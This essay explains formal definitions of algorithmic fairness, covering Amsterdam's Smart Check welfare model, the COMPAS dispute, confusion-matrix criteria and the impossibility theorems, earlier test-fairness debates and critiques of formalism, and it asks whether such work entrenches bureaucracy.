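# Formal definitions of fairness and accountability, and whether they entrench bureaucracy

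## What does it mean to formalise a social system, and what is bureaucratisation?

A formal definition of fairness is a mathematical condition that a decision system either meets or fails. For example, a condition might be that a bank's lending software wrongly refuses men and women at the same rate. Over roughly the past decade, researchers have proposed dozens of these conditions for systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, bail or a welfare payment. Accountability practices such as audits, impact assessments and public registers have developed alongside them, so that outsiders can find out how a system works and who is responsible for it. Some critics think this work concedes too much to the institutions it examines. They argue that to measure whether a welfare office treats people fairly, a researcher first has to accept the office's categories, records and idea of a mistake,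 and that passing the test may strengthen the office. Whether they are right depends partly on what formalising involves and partly on what we mean by bureaucracy.

### From a judgment to a score

When a resident of Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass it to investigators if something seems wrong. The investigators may demand bank records, summon the applicant to city hall and in some cases visit the applicant's home unannounced, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). An applicant can therefore face an investigation simply because one caseworker thought the application looked odd.

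In 2019 the city began designing a model called Smart Check to do this first reading, and in 2023 it tried the model on live applications. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the code and documentation. The model computes a risk score from 15 features of an application, including the applicant's assets, any earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. If *x* stands for these 15 values and *s*(*x*) for the score, the model flags the application for further investigation when *s*(*x*) > 0.56.

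That short rule rests on several choices. The city had to turn a loose question (does anything here look wrong?) into a yes-or-no question (is this application "investigation-worthy"?), a step researchers call problem formulation. It also had to decide which facts about a person would count. According to the *Researchworthiness* entry in the Algorithm Register, the Dutch government's public list of official algorithms, the city took these from records it already held: addresses and housing from the population register, and income, assets and past benefits from its own welfare files. For examples of right answers, it used about 3,400 past investigations, although it admitted to Lighthouse Reports that its labelling was prone to subjective interpretation. Finally, someone had to choose the figure of 0.56 used in the rule.

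Formalisation restates a social activity as defined categories, variables, rules or a mathematical objective. *Reflexive Design for Fairness and Other Human Values in Formal Models* (Fish and Stark, 2021) describes how this usually happens in machine learning. A practitioner picks a generic template, such as sorting cases into two classes, because it resembles the problem. They then choose a measure of success, typically accuracy, and test algorithms against it. Fairness tends to be added as a constraint on the sorting. Amsterdam likewise formalised both a task, spotting doubtful applications, and a value, treating applicants fairly. To test for fairness, it counted flags and mistaken flags, using the meanings the task had already fixed.

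Formalisation brings real gains. Two applicants with the same fifteen values get the same score, whoever is on duty. The model can score every application. Anyone with the data can count how often it wrongly flags Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, or work out how many people a cut-off of 0.6 would spare. Similar checks on caseworkers are possible only after somebody has recorded each caseworker's decisions, which is already a step towards formalising their work.

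Formalising a system leaves out detail. Suppose two applicants each have four addresses on file. One left a violent partner and stayed with a series of friends, while the other never lived where he said he did. A caseworker who telephones them may learn the difference, but the data field holds a four in both cases. An omission is not necessarily a fault, however, since Amsterdam deliberately left out gender, nationality, age and postcodes to protect people. Staff can also recover lost detail later. In Amsterdam, one employee checked each flag, another investigated and a third made the final decision. But nobody reconsiders at any later step whether the office should be investigating applicants in this way at all.

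### Bureaucracy as Weber described it

Amsterdam's welfare office was a bureaucracy long before it used a model. Most later writers on bureaucracy start from the account by the German sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920) in *Bureaucracy* (Weber, 1921), published posthumously. In Weber's account of modern officialdom, rules fix what each office may do and what force it may use. The offices form a hierarchy, in which higher ones supervise lower ones and members of the public can appeal upwards. Officials work from written documents, "the files", have expert training and do the job full time. They follow general rules that anyone with the training can learn, instead of issuing a new command for each person. Weber contrasts this with rule by privilege and favour, where decisions depend on whom the ruler likes. He thought the description also fitted large private firms, which matters here because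 employers and banks score people too.

The impersonality is clearest in Roth and Wittich's 1968 translation of *Economy and Society*, the larger work to which the text belongs, where officials conduct business by "calculable rules" and "without regard for persons". Weber thought a developed bureaucracy was faster, more precise and usually cheaper than other forms of administration, much as machines are compared with hand production. He conceded that it also hinders officials from handling each case in the way that suits it best, and he saw that people would disagree about this trade-off. Equality before the law protects everyone from arbitrary favour, but people without property want the administration to even out their chances in life, which requires officials to look beyond the rules to the person. The caseworker's fifteen fields raise the same difficulty on a smaller scale.

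Sager and Rosser (2021), in *Weberian Bureaucracy*, stress that Weber's model was an "ideal type", a deliberately one-sided construct that historians can compare with real offices to see where they differ. He was not recommending it, but after the Second World War writers on public administration made it the scapegoat for hierarchy and red tape.

The ordinary word "bureaucracy" is also used both to describe and to criticise. In *What is Bureaucracy and What is its Future?*, the political philosopher Eugene Kamenka (1989) separates its "descriptive core" from its "pejorative overtones". He defines the core as routine administration on so large a scale that it needs a hierarchy, rules, files and limited delegated powers. This covers an office that pays pensions on time as well as one that loses files. Slowness, needless forms and officials who have become the real rulers are further charges,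 which may well be true of a given office but need evidence.

Irimia and Foster, in *Rule by Algorithm* (2025), trace the darker sense from Dickens, Kafka and Orwell to government by software, which they persuasively present as the latest of many record-keeping technologies. They also forecast that the old nightmares will return, but they rely mostly on novels, films and cartoons, which are better evidence of what people fear from bureaucracy than of how often it harms them.

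Bureaucratisation happens when this form of administration spreads into more of social life, or becomes more rigid where it already exists. It is a matter of degree, and Kamenka speaks of points on a continuum. Weber's explanations for it include standing armies, policing, welfare policy, a market economy that needs quick and predictable officials, and mass democracy, which demands equal treatment. Fairness formulas are at most a late addition to these pressures. Weber also thought that a mature bureaucracy was one of the social structures "hardest to destroy", and that it would readily work for whoever gained control of it.

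### Legibility

Weber describes the office itself, while James C. Scott, the political scientist who wrote *Seeing Like a State*, was more interested in what an office has to do to the people and places outside it before it can administer them. He called the result legibility. In the lead essay of Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, Scott explains it with a road in Connecticut. People in Durham call it the Guilford Road because it goes to Guilford, and people in Guilford call it the Durham Road. These names work for residents but are useless to an ambulance dispatcher, since several nearby towns have a Durham Road of their own, so the state calls it Route 77.

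Permanent surnames have a comparable history. When Florence tried to register its subjects for taxation in 1427, about a third of households in the city declared a second name, compared with a tenth in the countryside, where the administration hardly reached.

Scott's more important point is that a simplified description can change the thing it describes when people in power act on it. France taxed houses by their number of doors and windows, a sensible proxy for size, and peasants responded by building with as few openings as they could, which did lasting harm to their health. In eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony, foresters first described forests only by their timber yield, using sample plots and five standard tree sizes. Then they planted forests to match their tables, in straight rows of one species and one age. This worked very well for nearly a century, until the soil was exhausted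 and growth slowed.

Scott chose his cases to show the danger of simplification, but he accepts that all administration requires it. He writes that delivering benefits to people with a particular disability requires legibility just as surveillance does, and that large-scale capitalism simplifies at least as much as the state. *Promiscuous, Productive Ideas*, a reply in the same Cato Unbound exchange, argues that standard names lose local knowledge but let far more people coordinate. For fairness criteria, the forest raises a more specific worry than the road sign does, which is that an office will go on to fit its applicants to the number that describes it.

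### The researchers who write the definitions

Much of the work on fairness criteria comes from the community around the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT). The community met in a machine learning workshop for over four years before holding its first full conference in New York in February 2018. FAccT announced 17 peer-reviewed papers and more than 450 attendees for that conference. In 2019 the conference affiliated with the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists. It was called FAT* until 2020.

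Laufer, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Four Years of FAccT*, read all 224 papers from the first four conferences, up to 2021. They classed 61 per cent as science and engineering, 30 per cent as humanities, social science or arts, and 10 per cent as law, with some overlap. Fairness was a topic in 69 per cent of the papers, and most of those dealt with unequal outcomes between social groups. Work on accountability mainly offered technical auditing tools or industry standards, with little on regulation. Legal, ethical and social-scientific papers became more common over the period. In an advance notice of the 2020 call for papers, a committee member announced a new track for the social sciences and humanities, arguing that fairness takes "more than just a computational tweak".

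Computer scientists wanted definitions they could test partly because their methods require them. An engineer can tell software to reduce a quantity only after somebody has said how to compute it. In one of the two papers that won awards in 2018, Aditya Krishna Menon and Robert Williamson worked out how much accuracy a classifier loses by satisfying a fairness condition, and supplied an algorithm for making the trade-off. They could not have done this without a definition of fairness. Definitions also help outsiders, because a company can argue for years over the word "biased" but has less room to dispute a count. The other award went to a study of software that helps screen calls to a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, so from the first conference some members of the community were studying a working public agency.

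### Three claims

The complaint that this research entrenches bureaucracy contains three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

One claim is that formal criteria depend on a bureaucratic description of the problem. In Amsterdam, a "false positive" was a person whom the model flagged but whose application city staff then judged not to need investigation. Any criterion that counts false positives this way relies on the staff's judgments. The claim is supported wherever researchers cannot compute a criterion without the institution's categories and decisions. It is weakened where they can use other material, such as an independent review of the files or applicants' own accounts of how an investigation affected them, and where a formal model leads people to reject an official category. Every count needs categories, even one by a tenants' union, so the claim is trivial unless it means that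 the categories must be the institution's own.

The strengthening claim is that meeting a fairness criterion causes an institution to become more powerful or harder to challenge. Evidence for it would be an agency that passed a test and then gained money, legal powers or a wider field of operation that it would not otherwise have had, or that used the result to defeat an objection. Evidence against it would be agencies that shrank or scrapped a system after a failed test, or that grew just as fast with no test at all. Some such comparison is necessary because Weber's other pressures operate throughout, and an institution's survival alone is weak evidence if mature bureaucracies survive nearly everything.

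The paperwork claim is that work on fairness and accountability itself turns into procedure. Adam Clair, in Real Life's *Rule by Nobody*, argues that regulating algorithms would take "labyrinthine bureaucracies" of its own, and so repeat the problem. He is right by definition if every new rule counts as bureaucracy, but it is harder to establish whether the new rules restrain anybody. The Algorithm Register lists a data protection assessment, a human rights assessment, an ethical guide and a security scan for Smart Check. The length of the list doesn't show whether any of them changed a decision. The claim would hold if such documents multiplied without changing decisions, but it would fail if officials changed or stopped systems because of them, or if applicants used them to win appeals.

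A criterion can badly misdescribe a problem without adding any bureaucracy. Laufer and colleagues found 75 FAccT papers that used a ready-made dataset, and nearly a fifth of these used Adult Income, a public table of American census records. A fairness measure tested on that table may miss most of what matters about discrimination at work without giving any office new forms, staff or powers. An accurate description can also add bureaucracy. Route 77 is an accurate name for the road, and it helps the tax assessor as well as the ambulance. An agency may also spend so long on its fairness paperwork that it completes fewer investigations than before, in which case the paperwork claim would be true of it and the strengthening claim false.

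## How does fairness become a formula, and what can the formulas prove?

Amsterdam's count of the people whom Smart Check flagged without good reason fills one cell of a four-cell table, which sorts people by whether they were flagged and whether there was good reason to flag them. Most fairness criteria for yes-or-no decisions compare numbers from this table across groups. The criteria differ on which numbers should match, and arithmetic limits how many can match at once.

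### Four kinds of result

Suppose a welfare office flags some applications and passes the rest, and later learns which applications contained an irregularity. Each applicant then falls into one cell of a table called a confusion matrix.

| | Passed | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No irregularity | True negative (TN) | False positive (FP) |
| Irregularity | False negative (FN) | True positive (TP) |

"Positive" only means that the system selected the case. In welfare checks and bail hearings, being selected is usually bad for the person. Lending researchers often use the word for a borrower who will repay, so their false positive is someone who gets a loan and defaults.

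The table gives four rates. The base rate, *p*, is the share of the group that has the outcome, or (TP + FN) divided by the size of the group. The false positive rate (FPR) is FP / (FP + TN), the share of people with clean applications whom the office flags. The false negative rate (FNR) is FN / (FN + TP), the share of irregular applications that it misses. The positive predictive value (PPV) is TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged people who turn out to have an irregularity. The FPR and the PPV are easy to confuse because both concern mistaken flags. An applicant with a clean application cares about the FPR because it is her risk of a needless investigation, while an investigator reviewing a flagged file cares about the PPV because it is the chance that the file has an irregularity.

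Filling in the table requires knowing the outcome for everyone, including the people who were not flagged. An office that investigates only the people it flags never learns which of the others had irregularities, so it can work out its PPV but neither of its error rates. Banks similarly cannot observe whether the applicants they refused would have repaid.

### What the criteria compare

One simple idea is to hide people's group membership from the system, as Amsterdam did when it left out gender and nationality. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call this ineffective because the remaining data often reveal what the designers removed. Most researchers therefore compare the system's results across groups.

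Demographic parity (also called statistical parity) holds when the office flags the same share of each group, so that (TP + FP) divided by the group's size is equal across groups. It reflects the moral idea that burdens and benefits should fall evenly on groups. *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning* (Gajane and Pechenizkiy, 2017) matches it to a collective form of egalitarianism and describes affirmative action in India and the United States as its largest application. The criterion does not use recorded outcomes, which is an advantage where past discrimination has distorted the records. It takes as given the choice of groups and the view that differences between them should not affect the totals. A looser version, which Hardt and his co-authors connect with the "80% rule" in American legal writing, allows a gap as long as one group's selection rate is more than four-fifths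 of the other's.

*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) pointed out a serious weakness in demographic parity. A bank could lend to the best applicants from one group and to careless ones from the other, and still pass if it approved the same percentage of each. Hardt and colleagues add that the criterion forbids even a perfect predictor whenever the groups default at different rates. This second objection is weaker where the defaults partly result from earlier unfair treatment, such as worse loan terms.

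When false positive rates are equal, people who do not have the outcome run the same risk of being wrongly flagged, whatever their group. Equalised odds, defined by Hardt and colleagues, requires false negative rates to be equal as well. They also proposed a weaker condition, equal opportunity, for decisions that grant a benefit. In lending, it requires that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one in every group. An institution can meet either condition without rebuilding its model, by setting different cut-offs for different groups and sometimes choosing between cut-offs at random. Hardt and colleagues see this as useful because the institution then bears more of the burden of poor predictions and has a reason to collect better data.

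All of these error-rate criteria treat the recorded outcome as the truth. Gajane and Pechenizkiy pair equal opportunity with the political philosopher John Rawls, but the resemblance is loose. Rawls was concerned with whether people of similar talent and ambition have similar prospects whatever their background. The formula compares only people who would repay a loan, and leaves out how they became able to repay it.

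Equal predictive value, or predictive parity, holds when the PPV is the same in every group. A flag is then equally good evidence whatever a person's group, so an official has no reason to discount it for some groups. Calibration applies the same idea to each score. Among people in each group who score 0.7, about 70 per cent should have the outcome. A calibrated score can still fail predictive parity at a given cut-off, because one group's members may cluster just above the cut-off and another's far above it.

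A calibrated system can also make crude judgments. If half of one group and a fifth of another have the outcome, a system could give everyone in the first group a score of 0.5 and everyone in the second 0.2. These scores would be perfectly calibrated, even though they depend only on group membership. Like the error-rate criteria, calibration takes the recorded outcomes as given.

Dwork and colleagues started from individuals instead. People who are similar for the purpose at hand should get similar treatment, an idea that *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) links to Aristotle's "justice as consistency". The condition is

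*D*(*M*(*x*), *M*(*y*)) ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*)

where *x* and *y* are two people, *M*(*x*) gives the probability of each decision about *x*, *D* measures the gap between two sets of probabilities, and *d* is the distance between the people, from 0 to 1. If two welfare applicants are 0.05 apart, their chances of a flag may differ by at most five percentage points. This is stricter than it looks. Smart Check's rule flagged an applicant who scored 0.57 and passed one who scored 0.55, so it broke the condition unless those two applicants counted as completely different. Dwork and colleagues avoid such jumps by letting the system decide partly at random.

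Choosing the distance *d* involves nearly all the moral judgment. Dwork and colleagues imagine a regulator imposing it or a civil rights organisation proposing it, with theLIST kept public and open to revision, and they admit that obtaining one is among the most challenging parts of their framework. Gajane and Pechenizkiy observe that a system can satisfy the condition and still discriminate if the distance itself depends on race. But the proposal does show that a fairness criterion can use a standard set outside the office making the decision. Individual fairness implies demographic parity only when the two groups as a whole are close together under the chosen distance.

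Another definition, counterfactual fairness, holds when a prediction would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group. It fits the everyday meaning of discrimination well, but applying it requires a causal account of what else in the person's life would have been different, and the records are seldom enough to establish one.

### Why the rates cannot all match

Take a group of *N* people, of whom *Np* have the outcome. The system catches a share (1 − FNR) of them, so TP = *Np*(1 − FNR). Among flagged people, the ratio of wrong flags to right ones is (1 − PPV)/PPV. Multiplying TP by this ratio gives FP, and dividing FP by the *N*(1 − *p*) people who do not have the outcome gives the false positive rate:

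FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) used this identity to show that predictive parity and equal error rates conflict when base rates differ. The identity only rearranges definitions, so it holds for any group and any method of making decisions.

Suppose that half of group A and a fifth of group B have the outcome, and that the system has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in both. With 1,000 people in each group, the counts are:

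| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Have the outcome | 500 | 200 |
| Rightly flagged (TP) | 300 | 120 |
| Missed (FN) | 200 | 80 |
| Wrongly flagged (FP) | 200 | 80 |
| Rightly passed (TN) | 300 | 720 |
| False positive rate | 200/500 = 40% | 80/800 = 10% |

The identity gives the same answers, 1 × 0.667 × 0.6 = 0.4 for group A and 0.25 × 0.667 × 0.6 = 0.1 for group B. An innocent member of group A is four times as likely to be flagged as an innocent member of group B, even if nobody dislikes group A.

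The office can narrow the gap in false positive rates, but the groups will then differ on another measure. If it keeps the PPV at 0.6 and cuts group A's false positive rate to 10 per cent, it will miss 425 of the 500 people in group A who have the outcome, instead of 200. It could also equalise both error rates by judging group B less accurately, wrongly flagging 320 people there instead of 80, but then a flag in group B would be right only 27 per cent of the time. Using better information about group A would be preferable. If that cut wrong flags in group A to 50 without missing anyone else, the error rates would match, but a flag would be right 86 per cent of the time in group A and 60 per cent in group B.

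The conflict disappears when the base rates are equal. It also disappears if the system never flags anyone wrongly, since the middle term of the identity is then zero. Using criminal justice data, Chouldechova found that letting the groups' PPVs differ slightly made a wide range of error rates mathematically possible. A real predictor may not be able to reach every combination in that range, but her result suggests that giving up exact equality on one measure can allow a large improvement on another.

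*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a related theorem about scores. It considers calibration within each group and two "balance" conditions, which require both groups to have the same average score among people who have the outcome, and the same average score among people who do not. All three conditions can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the system predicts perfectly.

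The numbers above show why. Let *u* be the average score of people without the outcome and *v* the average score of people with it. The balance conditions make *u* and *v* the same in both groups. Calibrated scores are accurate on average, so each group's average score equals its base rate. Group A therefore gives 0.5*u* + 0.5*v* = 0.5, and group B gives 0.8*u* + 0.2*v* = 0.2. These simplify to *u* + *v* = 1 and 4*u* + *v* = 1, so *u* = 0 and *v* = 1. Everyone without the outcome must score 0 and everyone with it must score 1, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be the same and have many solutions.

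Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version, in which the data must come closer to one of the two exceptions as the three conditions come closer to holding. They showed that demographic parity conflicts both with calibration and with the pair of balance conditions whenever base rates differ. All of these results apply whether a computer produces the scores or a caseworker estimates each applicant's risk by hand.

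### The COMPAS dispute

This arithmetic was behind a public dispute in 2016 over COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. The case is still used in teaching, and *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (Chiodo, 2026) includes it in a course for Cambridge mathematics students. Broward County, Florida, used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. Reporters at the newsroom ProPublica obtained two years of scores through a public records request and matched them with later criminal records. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending and treated any score above 4 as "higher risk". The figures below come from the counts in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*.

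| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number in the sample | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica stressed the error rates. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white defendants who did not reoffend to carry a higher-risk label, and white defendants who did reoffend were much more likely than black defendants who did to have received a low score. The vendor, Northpointe (later renamed Equivant), rejected the charge of racial bias. Its *Response to ProPublica* objects that the reporters chose statistics that ignored the groups' different base rates of reoffending. The company instead stressed predictive parity, and a higher-risk label did correspond to roughly the same likelihood of reoffending in both groups.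 A separate reply by the researcher Anthony Flores and his co-authors found the scores well calibrated.

ProPublica and Northpointe could both be right about the numbers because they measured different things. ProPublica calculated what share of the people who did not reoffend had been labelled higher risk by COMPAS. Northpointe calculated what share of the people labelled higher risk went on to reoffend. *This Thing Called Fairness* (Mulligan, Kroll and colleagues, 2019) attributes the bitterness of the dispute partly to a lack of clarity about how each side was assessing fairness.

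Northpointe's point about base rates was sound, but it explained only part of the gap in false positive rates. The term *p*/(1 − *p*) is 1.06 for black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants, so even with equal PPVs and equal false negative rates, the false positive rate would have been about 1.6 times as high for black defendants. It was actually 1.9 times as high. The difference arose because COMPAS missed a much smaller share of black reoffenders than of white reoffenders, which the slightly higher PPV for black defendants only partly offset. Differences in criminal history do not fully account for the gap either. Among people who did not reoffend, Chouldechova found that the odds of a higher-risk label were still 1.72 times as high for black defendants after adjusting for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge.

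How much this matters depends on how the labels are used. Chouldechova imagined a rule that gives the minimum penalty to people with low scores and the maximum to everyone else. Among people who never reoffend, the two groups' average penalties would differ by the gap in false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the maximum and minimum penalties. If the maximum were a year in jail longer than the minimum, ProPublica's rates would mean that black defendants who did not reoffend spent about two and a half months longer in jail, on average, than white defendants who did not. As far as the data show, no judge in Broward County followed such a rule, but the example explains why predictive parity might not reassure a defendant.

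*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) reports that ProPublica kept too many reoffenders in its two-year sample, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. The mistake inflated the predictive values but had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so it doesn't undermine ProPublica's main finding.

A deeper problem is that every rate in the table treats an arrest as an offence. Chouldechova cites FBI figures in which police cleared 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19.4 per cent of property crimes. Many people in the "did not reoffend" row may have reoffended without getting caught, and if police catch reoffenders in one group more often than in the other, all the comparisons change. ProPublica attacked the tool and Northpointe defended it, but both relied on the same police and court records. In this case, at least, both sides' criteria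 did depend on the institution's own description of events.

### The same argument fifty years earlier

Researchers on educational and employment tests had already worked on many of these questions. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces their work to the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned discrimination by larger employers and by institutions that received federal money. People then asked whether the tests used for hiring and college admission broke the law. In 1966 the psychologist Robert Guion proposed that people with equal chances of success in a job should have equal chances of getting it, an early form of individual fairness. The same year T. Anne Cleary of the Educational Testing Service called a test biased if its predictions for some group were consistently too high or too low. She compared admission test scores with college grades at three institutions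 and found little sign of bias against black students.

In 1969 the newly formed Association of Black Psychologists called for a moratorium on standardised tests, which it saw as a way of denying people economic opportunities. Some defenders of testing replied that interviews would be even more subjective.

In 1971 Robert Thorndike objected that a test could pass Cleary's check and still produce unequal errors. He wanted the ratio of people selected to people who would succeed to be the same in each group. The invented office above meets this criterion, since it flags 500 people in group A and 200 in group B, as many as have the outcome in each group, but its false positive rates are still 40 and 10 per cent. Richard Darlington then restated both criteria as correlations. Let *c* be the correlation between group and actual success, and *q* the correlation between test score and success. Cleary's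 criterion requires the correlation between group and score to equal *c*/*q*, while Thorndike's requires it to equal *c*. The two agree only if the test predicts success perfectly (*q* = 1) or success is unrelated to group (*c* = 0). These are essentially the exceptions that Kleinberg and colleagues found 45 years later for a different set of criteria.

In 1973, Nancy Cole proposed what is now called equal opportunity, and Robert Linn described predictive parity without recommending it. By 1976, when the *Journal of Educational Measurement* devoted an issue to the subject, Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick had defined the equivalent of equalised odds. The work nearly stopped after that. Petersen and Novick thought the criteria distracted from finding a rational basis for helping disadvantaged people, and Linn argued that each criterion contained unstated values. In a 2001 retrospective, Cole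 and Michael Zieky found that the field had produced no agreed way to tell whether a test was fair.

The profession kept one narrower tool, which checks individual questions. It flags a question if people of equal ability but different groups answer it correctly at different rates. Because testers usually measure ability by the score on the test that contains the question, the tool can expose an odd question but is a poor way to find out whether the whole test measures the wrong thing.

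Government offices began applying definitions of fairness before there was agreement on them. In 1981 the United States Employment Service began ranking job applicants within their own ethnic group, a practice that yields demographic parity among test-takers at any cut-off. There was no public debate beforehand, but a fierce debate followed, and Congress ended the practice in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. Hutchinson and Mitchell conclude from this history that fairness research loses political support when its definitions stray too far from what the public means by fairness.

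### What the theorems settle

The theorems prove that when base rates differ between groups and predictions are imperfect, no system can satisfy certain attractive fairness criteria together. An agency therefore cannot keep a promise to be fair on every measure. Any real risk score will fail some reasonable test, so critics can nearly always find grounds for complaint, and a vendor can often find a test that its product passes.

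Kleinberg and colleagues expressly decline to recommend one criterion over another, and their proof gives no reason to prefer one. The choice depends on what the decision does to people, which can differ even when the numbers in the four cells are the same. Wrongly holding someone in jail is a grave harm, which is a reason to focus on false positives. If a high score led only to an offer of drug treatment or help with housing, a false negative might be worse, because someone who needed help would go without it.

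Hardt and colleagues also point out that their criteria, like the others that use only group, prediction and outcome, cannot distinguish between situations in which different causes produce the same statistics. Yet people may disagree about precisely those causes. The right response to a gap in loan defaults, for example, depends on whether lenders charged one group higher interest or its members had less stable work.

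The theorems also treat the base rate as fixed, although policy can change it. Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan School of Information, responds to the impossibility results by looking beyond the single decision to the conditions and policies around it. A welfare office that stopped treating a late form as an irregularity would immediately lower *p*, perhaps by more in one group than in another. It could also stop investigating applicants for small discrepancies, and the theorems have no bearing on whether it should.

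## What do formal fairness criteria leave out?

A confusion matrix cannot be used to decide whether it is fair for a welfare office to investigate small discrepancies at all, because the office must choose what to look for before anyone can count the results. Critics of formal criteria base their case on such questions. They argue that researchers replace a social ideal with a measurable condition, that this condition then narrows the reforms people consider, and that an institution can satisfy it while treating people badly.

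### A condition in place of an ideal

*The Myth in the Methodology* (Green and Hu, 2018) is an early and compact version of the argument. Green and Hu observe that people can usually recognise unfairness in a particular case, but "fairness" means little until somebody specifies what an institution owes to whom. Nearly everyone can accept the maxim behind individual fairness, that similar people should get similar treatment, because it leaves open which features make two people similar. For Green and Hu, the real disagreement is about those features. Their criticism is fair to anyone who treats how to measure similarity as a technical detail, but less fair to Dwork and colleagues, who knew how hard the choice would be.

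Green and Hu also object that group criteria only compare one group with another. ProPublica's counts imply that COMPAS misclassified about 36 per cent of black defendants and 33 per cent of white defendants. A tool that is wrong about a third of the time is a poor basis for jailing anyone, even if its mistakes are spread evenly between groups.

Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, give the starker example of a judge who denies everyone parole regardless of the facts. If a denial counts as a flag, the false positive rate is 100 per cent in every group and the false negative rate is zero, so the judge satisfies both demographic parity and equalised odds. The prisoners can still complain that the judge ignored their cases, and that complaint doesn't depend on how anyone else was treated.

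Fazelpour and Lipton trace this omission to a method political philosophers call ideal theory. A researcher describes a fair world as one in which some statistic is equal across groups, measures how far the real world falls short, and adjusts the algorithm to close the gap. But the size of the gap doesn't show what caused it or who ought to repair it.

A score can also change what officials care about. Green and Hu point out that a court has to balance several aims in sentencing: keeping offenders from committing more crimes, deterring other people, rehabilitating offenders and punishing them justly. Only the first has a rigorous statistical measure, which is predicted reoffending. A judge who receives that prediction may start to give that aim more weight than the others, which would change sentencing policy without any debate in a legislature. Green and Hu present this as a danger and do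 not show that it happened.

These objections are strongest when someone uses a criterion to certify that a system is fair, and weaker when an investigator treats the same numbers as a warning sign and looks for their cause.

### Five traps

*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) attributes these omissions to abstraction, the basic computing habit of treating part of a system as a box with inputs and outputs and ignoring whatever surrounds it. This works well for a sorting routine, but a court or a welfare office is harder to separate from its surroundings. The paper describes five "traps" that result. The table defines each one, following *The Fairness Field Guide*, and gives a hypothetical example.

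| Trap | The mistake | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | Modelling only part of the system that is supposed to be fair | A model flags two groups at equal rates, but investigators search the homes of one group far more often. |
| Portability | Reusing a tool in a social setting it was not designed for | A county takes a cut-off chosen for bail hearings and uses it to decide which parents to investigate. |
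| Formalism | Taking a formula for the whole meaning of fairness, which also depends on procedure, context and argument | Error rates are equal, but an applicant never learns why the office flagged her and so cannot reply. |
| Ripple effect | Overlooking how a new tool changes the behaviour and values of the people around it | Judges who receive a reoffending score gradually stop asking about rehabilitation. |
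| Solutionism | Failing to consider that the best remedy may involve no technology | An office buys a model to catch mistakes that a clearer application form would have prevented. |

More modelling can help with some of these omissions. A researcher can add the home searches to a model that left them out, or try to predict how judges might change their habits. But adding variables will not give the applicant a chance to reply, or show the office that it should have rewritten its form.

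*Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (2021) finds the framing trap in a common research question, how much accuracy a system must give up to become fairer. Such studies usually measure accuracy as agreement with past records. If those records reflect past unfairness, a model that departs from them may lose "accuracy" without making worse decisions.

The list describes mistakes that researchers can make but doesn't estimate how often they make them. Still, it clarifies the claim that formal criteria depend on a bureaucratic description, because the information a model omits is often information the office never recorded.

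### Formalism in computing and in law

Green and Viljoen (2020), in *Algorithmic Realism*, argue that well-meaning computer scientists keep making these mistakes because of a style of reasoning they call algorithmic formalism, which has three parts. The first is a belief in neutrality. An engineer who builds a model to predict crime may think she has avoided politics, although she has accepted the existing definition of crime. The second is internalism, the practice of judging an algorithm only by properties its mathematics can express, such as speed and accuracy, and treating everything else as fixed. For example, they quote research on risk scores that calls the reoffending rate a constraint outside the designers' direct control. The third is universalism, the assumption that algorithms are suitable for any problem.

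Green and Viljoen do not think formalism is bad in itself, and they credit formal methods with many of computing's best results. Nobody can distribute water or run a school system without formalising something. The trouble comes when people forget what they left out. On this point Green and Viljoen draw on Scott, who says that formal knowledge requires "a narrowing of vision".

Green and Viljoen's most useful idea is "formalist incorporation", in which a researcher answers an objection to a model by adding the objection to the model. In one case they cite, community resistance had blocked an algorithm, and the paper describing the algorithm said that the families' concerns could be "modeled as objectives within our general formulation". In another, researchers found that commercial systems for analysing faces worked worse on dark-skinned women than on light-skinned men. The main response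 was to make the systems more accurate for everyone, and one such effort targeted homeless people of colour to collect images of their faces. Better accuracy did not help people who objected to being watched, and Green and Viljoen suggest that it could make facial recognition look more legitimate. They regard most work on fairness criteria as the same kind of response. They say such work can improve algorithms without giving researchers a way to ask whether an algorithm should be used in a given setting.

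They look to American law for a solution. From about 1860 to the First World War, leading jurists treated law as a science in which a judge could deduce the right result from a few general principles. In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the Supreme Court struck down a limit on working hours because it interfered with the individual's liberty to make contracts. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes dissented, writing that "General propositions do not decide concrete cases." The legal realists who followed him argued that a principle such as liberty supports several incompatible rulings, so a judge who claims to deduce one is in fact choosing among them. They wanted people to judge legal decisions by their effects.

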